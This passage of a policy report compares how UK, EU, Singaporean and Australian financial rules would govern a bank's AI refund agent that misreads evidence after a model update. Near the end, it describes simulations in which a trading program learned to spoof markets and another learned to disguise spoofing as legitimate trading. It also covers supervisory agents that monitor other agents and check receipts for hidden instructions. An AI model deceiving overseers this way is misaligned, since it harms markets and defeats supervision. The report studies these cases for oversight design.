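In the Bank's reply of 1 April, Breeden rejected the criticism. She said that the PRA had deliberately included factors relevant to AI in its 2023 model risk principles and had made AI a supervisory priority for 2026. The Bank and the FCA had also set up a consortium with industry, which was studying dependence on shared suppliers, the use of AI in credit and trading, explainability, and contagion in markets. The Bank also supports an AI taskforce of industry and public authorities, which has published two severe cyber scenarios for firms to use in testing.

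The Bank has done a lot of work, but most of it is research, meetings and monitoring. The two scenarios concern attackers who use AI, so they would not help a bank prepare for mistakes by its own agent. The reply contains no new duty for the bank with the refund agent.

Ministers had made a different request in January, asking the PRA to help produce a plan for enabling safe AI innovation and to report annually on how its approach had supported innovation and growth. Breeden and Woods (2026) replied on the same day the Bank answered the committee. Both letters include a commitment to keep the "technology-agnostic approach" under review and to consider whether "further action or guardrails might be needed".

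Since then, the first supplier designations, the planned 2027 stress test and the FCA's examples of good practice have addressed part of the committee's criticism, but UK banks still have to decide for themselves how accurate an agent must be.

### Knight Capital and the rules on trading algorithms

Regulators have written detailed rules for automated systems before, and these address failures like the one behind Knight Capital's loss in 2012. On 1 August that year, the broker began using new trading software meant for eight servers, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of them. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never removed. On the server without the new software, the signal activated the old function, which no longer had a working check to stop it once an order was complete.

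Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and lost about $10 million a minute. The system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2010 market access rule already required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits. The commission penalized Knight under this rule, but the rule had not prevented the loss because Knight's controls were inadequate.

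The EU's algorithmic trading rules are much more detailed. They took effect in January 2018, and the UK kept them after leaving the EU. They do not apply to the refund agent because it does not trade. The table shows what similar rules would require and whether each would catch the agent's silent fault after a model update.

| Rule for trading algorithms | Equivalent for the refund agent | Would it catch the fault? |
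|---|---|---|
| Test before launch or a substantial update, and have a designated person authorise it | Run each model version on past disputes before it can pay anyone | Yes, if the tests include the evidence it misreads |
| Launch within preset limits | Give a new version 10% of disputes at first | No, but the daily loss would be $1,440 instead of $14,400 |
| Halt after a set number of repeated trades until staff restart the system | Halt after an unusual number of refunds | No, because refunds rise only from 117 to 122 an hour |
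| Raise real-time alerts within five seconds | Alert staff to an abnormal payment | No, because each payment looks normal |
| Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once | Cut off the payment system and cancel pending refunds | No, but it would limit the loss once someone noticed |

CPS 230, CPS 234 and the UK resilience rules do not specifically require any of these measures, though a bank might need some of them to meet its broader duties. The most useful measure for the refund agent is testing each substantial update and having a designated person approve it. Limits and alerts work better against a sudden burst like Knight's than against a slow loss. Regulators wrote the trading rules after several dramatic failures, and they do not yet have a comparable public record for agents in banking.

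The EU's definition of algorithmic trading is also worth copying. It covers trading in which a computer algorithm automatically decides matters such as an order's timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. That would include a trading agent built on a foundation model, although legislators had no such agent in mind. A regulator could similarly write a rule for any system that makes payments without a person approving each one. A bank could not avoid the rule by arguing that its software was not AI, and the rule would still apply if agents were built differently.

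### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued AI-specific guidelines in October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that they cover AI agents. The guidelines set out supervisory expectations but do not have the force of law. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations: clear accountability, managing risks throughout a system's life, managing third-party AI, and matching effort to risk. Firms are also accountable for AI that others develop or operate for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

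Under Singapore's draft guidelines of November 2025, the bank would have to enter the refund agent in an inventory and assess how serious its risks were before using it, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. SS1/23 also calls for an inventory, but it does not cover every UK bank, whereas Singapore's guidelines would apply to all financial institutions.

MAS also named prompt injection as a risk, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025), while CPS 234 does not mention it. *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (Sanganeria, 2026) adds that the draft expected human oversight to account for automation bias and decision fatigue. A bank that gave three clerks 20 seconds to approve each refund would struggle to meet that expectation. CPS 230 requires effective controls but does not specifically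 address how well people check a machine.

The MAS guidelines are specific to AI but still imprecise. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* called the draft less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act, but detailed enough to require major compliance work. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that firms still assess how best to meet the expectations in the final guidelines. The bank would probably still have to choose its own error limit and daily sample size.

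The guidelines have also been slow to take effect. The draft offered firms 12 months to prepare, but the final version gives them until October 2028, almost three years after the draft appeared, to meet the expectations on controls throughout a system's life. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for AI agents.

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* describes a framework, proposed by a group of companies under a MAS initiative, for authorising an agent's actions, bringing in a human and recording each decision. For the refund agent, this could mean a separate check before every payment, a clerk for claims with contradictory evidence, and a saved copy of each receipt. The framework is more specific than a general duty to manage AI risk and suits the refund agent better, but it is still only an industry proposal.

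### The EU's AI Act and DORA

EU banks are subject to both AI-specific and technology-neutral law. The AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. Legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must log events automatically and meet a declared level of accuracy. The people overseeing it must be able to stop it and stay alert to automation bias. A bank using AI for credit scoring must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. To avoid duplication, the act lets banks meet some of its duties by following the governance rules in existing financial law.

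None of these high-risk duties would apply to the refund agent, because deciding a disputed payment is not on the list. They probably would apply if the bank let the same agent decide who could have a $500 overdraft, even though the customer could have just as much at stake in either case. This is the main weakness of regulating by list, but legislators can add to the list later.

The act would still help the bank in two ways. Customers would generally have to be told that they were dealing with an AI system. More usefully, the developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it up-to-date information about its capabilities and limitations. Under CPS 230, an Australian bank would have to negotiate for that information. But the EU duty does not give the bank a right to refuse an update or to receive six months' notice of one.

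The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers all information technology at financial firms. Like CPS 230 and CPS 234, it requires firms to manage technology risks, test their defences and control suppliers, but it also sets numerical thresholds for reporting incidents. An incident that affects critical services generally counts as major if it meets at least two of several criteria, such as lasting more than 24 hours or costing more than €100,000.

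The refund agent's silent fault would meet both of those tests after about eight days. It is debatable whether a misread policy counts as a technology incident, because DORA's general definition requires a compromise of security. But for banks, DORA separately covers operational incidents that harm payment services, whether or not technology caused them. The bank would therefore probably have to report the fault within 24 hours of becoming aware of a major incident, while a large Australian or UK bank probably would not have to report it at all.

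The technology-neutral law does more to address this fault than the AI-specific law because it sets precise thresholds. APRA could do the same without defining an AI agent, but it would also need to require frequent checks so that the bank would notice the fault.

### International sound practices

Firms at the Bank's roundtables said that differences between national rules made compliance more expensive, slowed adoption and stopped them from using the same system across countries. Several wanted the Bank to push for more international agreement.

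The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 and other economies, made sound practices for firms' use of AI a priority for 2026. Breeden's reply describes this as work with the international bodies that set standards for banks, insurers and markets. FSB practices do not bind firms, so they would add no legal duties for the refund agent to those in CPS 230, CPS 234 or the UK rules. But they could influence what supervisors ask of firms. For example, if the practices included testing every model version, a bank would find it harder to tell APRA that such tests were unreasonable.

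### Supervising agents with other agents

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose a larger change, in which software, including AI agents, would do much of the supervising. They argue that current model risk rules assume static models and one-time validation. That slightly understates SR 11-7, which also called for ongoing monitoring, but they are right that periodic reviews can miss changes in an agent.

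The design has four layers. A module beside each model would monitor it and could intervene within milliseconds. The firm's own software would combine data from all the modules and restrict models when the overall figures looked wrong. Regulators would run their own agents on anonymised data from many firms, and independent auditors would run further checks.

For the refund agent, the nearest module could compare each payment with the ledger and check receipts for hidden instructions. The regulator's agent might detect that ten banks had received the same hidden wording in one week. CPS 230, CPS 234 and the UK rules do not require banks to provide the continuous data stream this would need.

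The evidence for the design comes from earlier simulations of spoofing, the practice of placing orders without intending to complete them in order to move the price. One trading program, given only the goal of maximising profit, learned to spoof. Another learned to disguise spoofing as legitimate trading, but eventually stopped spoofing when researchers paired it with a program trained to detect it. Kurshan and colleagues explain where such detectors would fit in their framework, but they did not build or test the framework, so the case study does not show that it would work.

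Regulators could also send compulsory changes to firms' controls through the system. This could fix a dangerous weakness quickly, but a mistaken change could stop refunds at every bank at once. An executive could then reasonably blame the regulator. The regulator's agent might also share a fault with the agents it supervised if both used the same foundation model. Kurshan and colleagues try to reduce that danger with varied and duplicate components, which would add to the cost.

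A regulator could get some of the benefit with much simpler software. Suppose five banks run refund agents on the same model, and each checks 50 decisions a day. If an update raises every agent's error rate from 1% to 4%, a bank that raises an alarm at three errors has a 32% chance of catching the fault on a given day. If the banks sent their results to APRA each day, APRA could combine them into a sample of 250 and set the alarm at seven errors. This would raise the daily chance of catching the fault to 87%, while false alarms would stay at about 1.4% of normal days.
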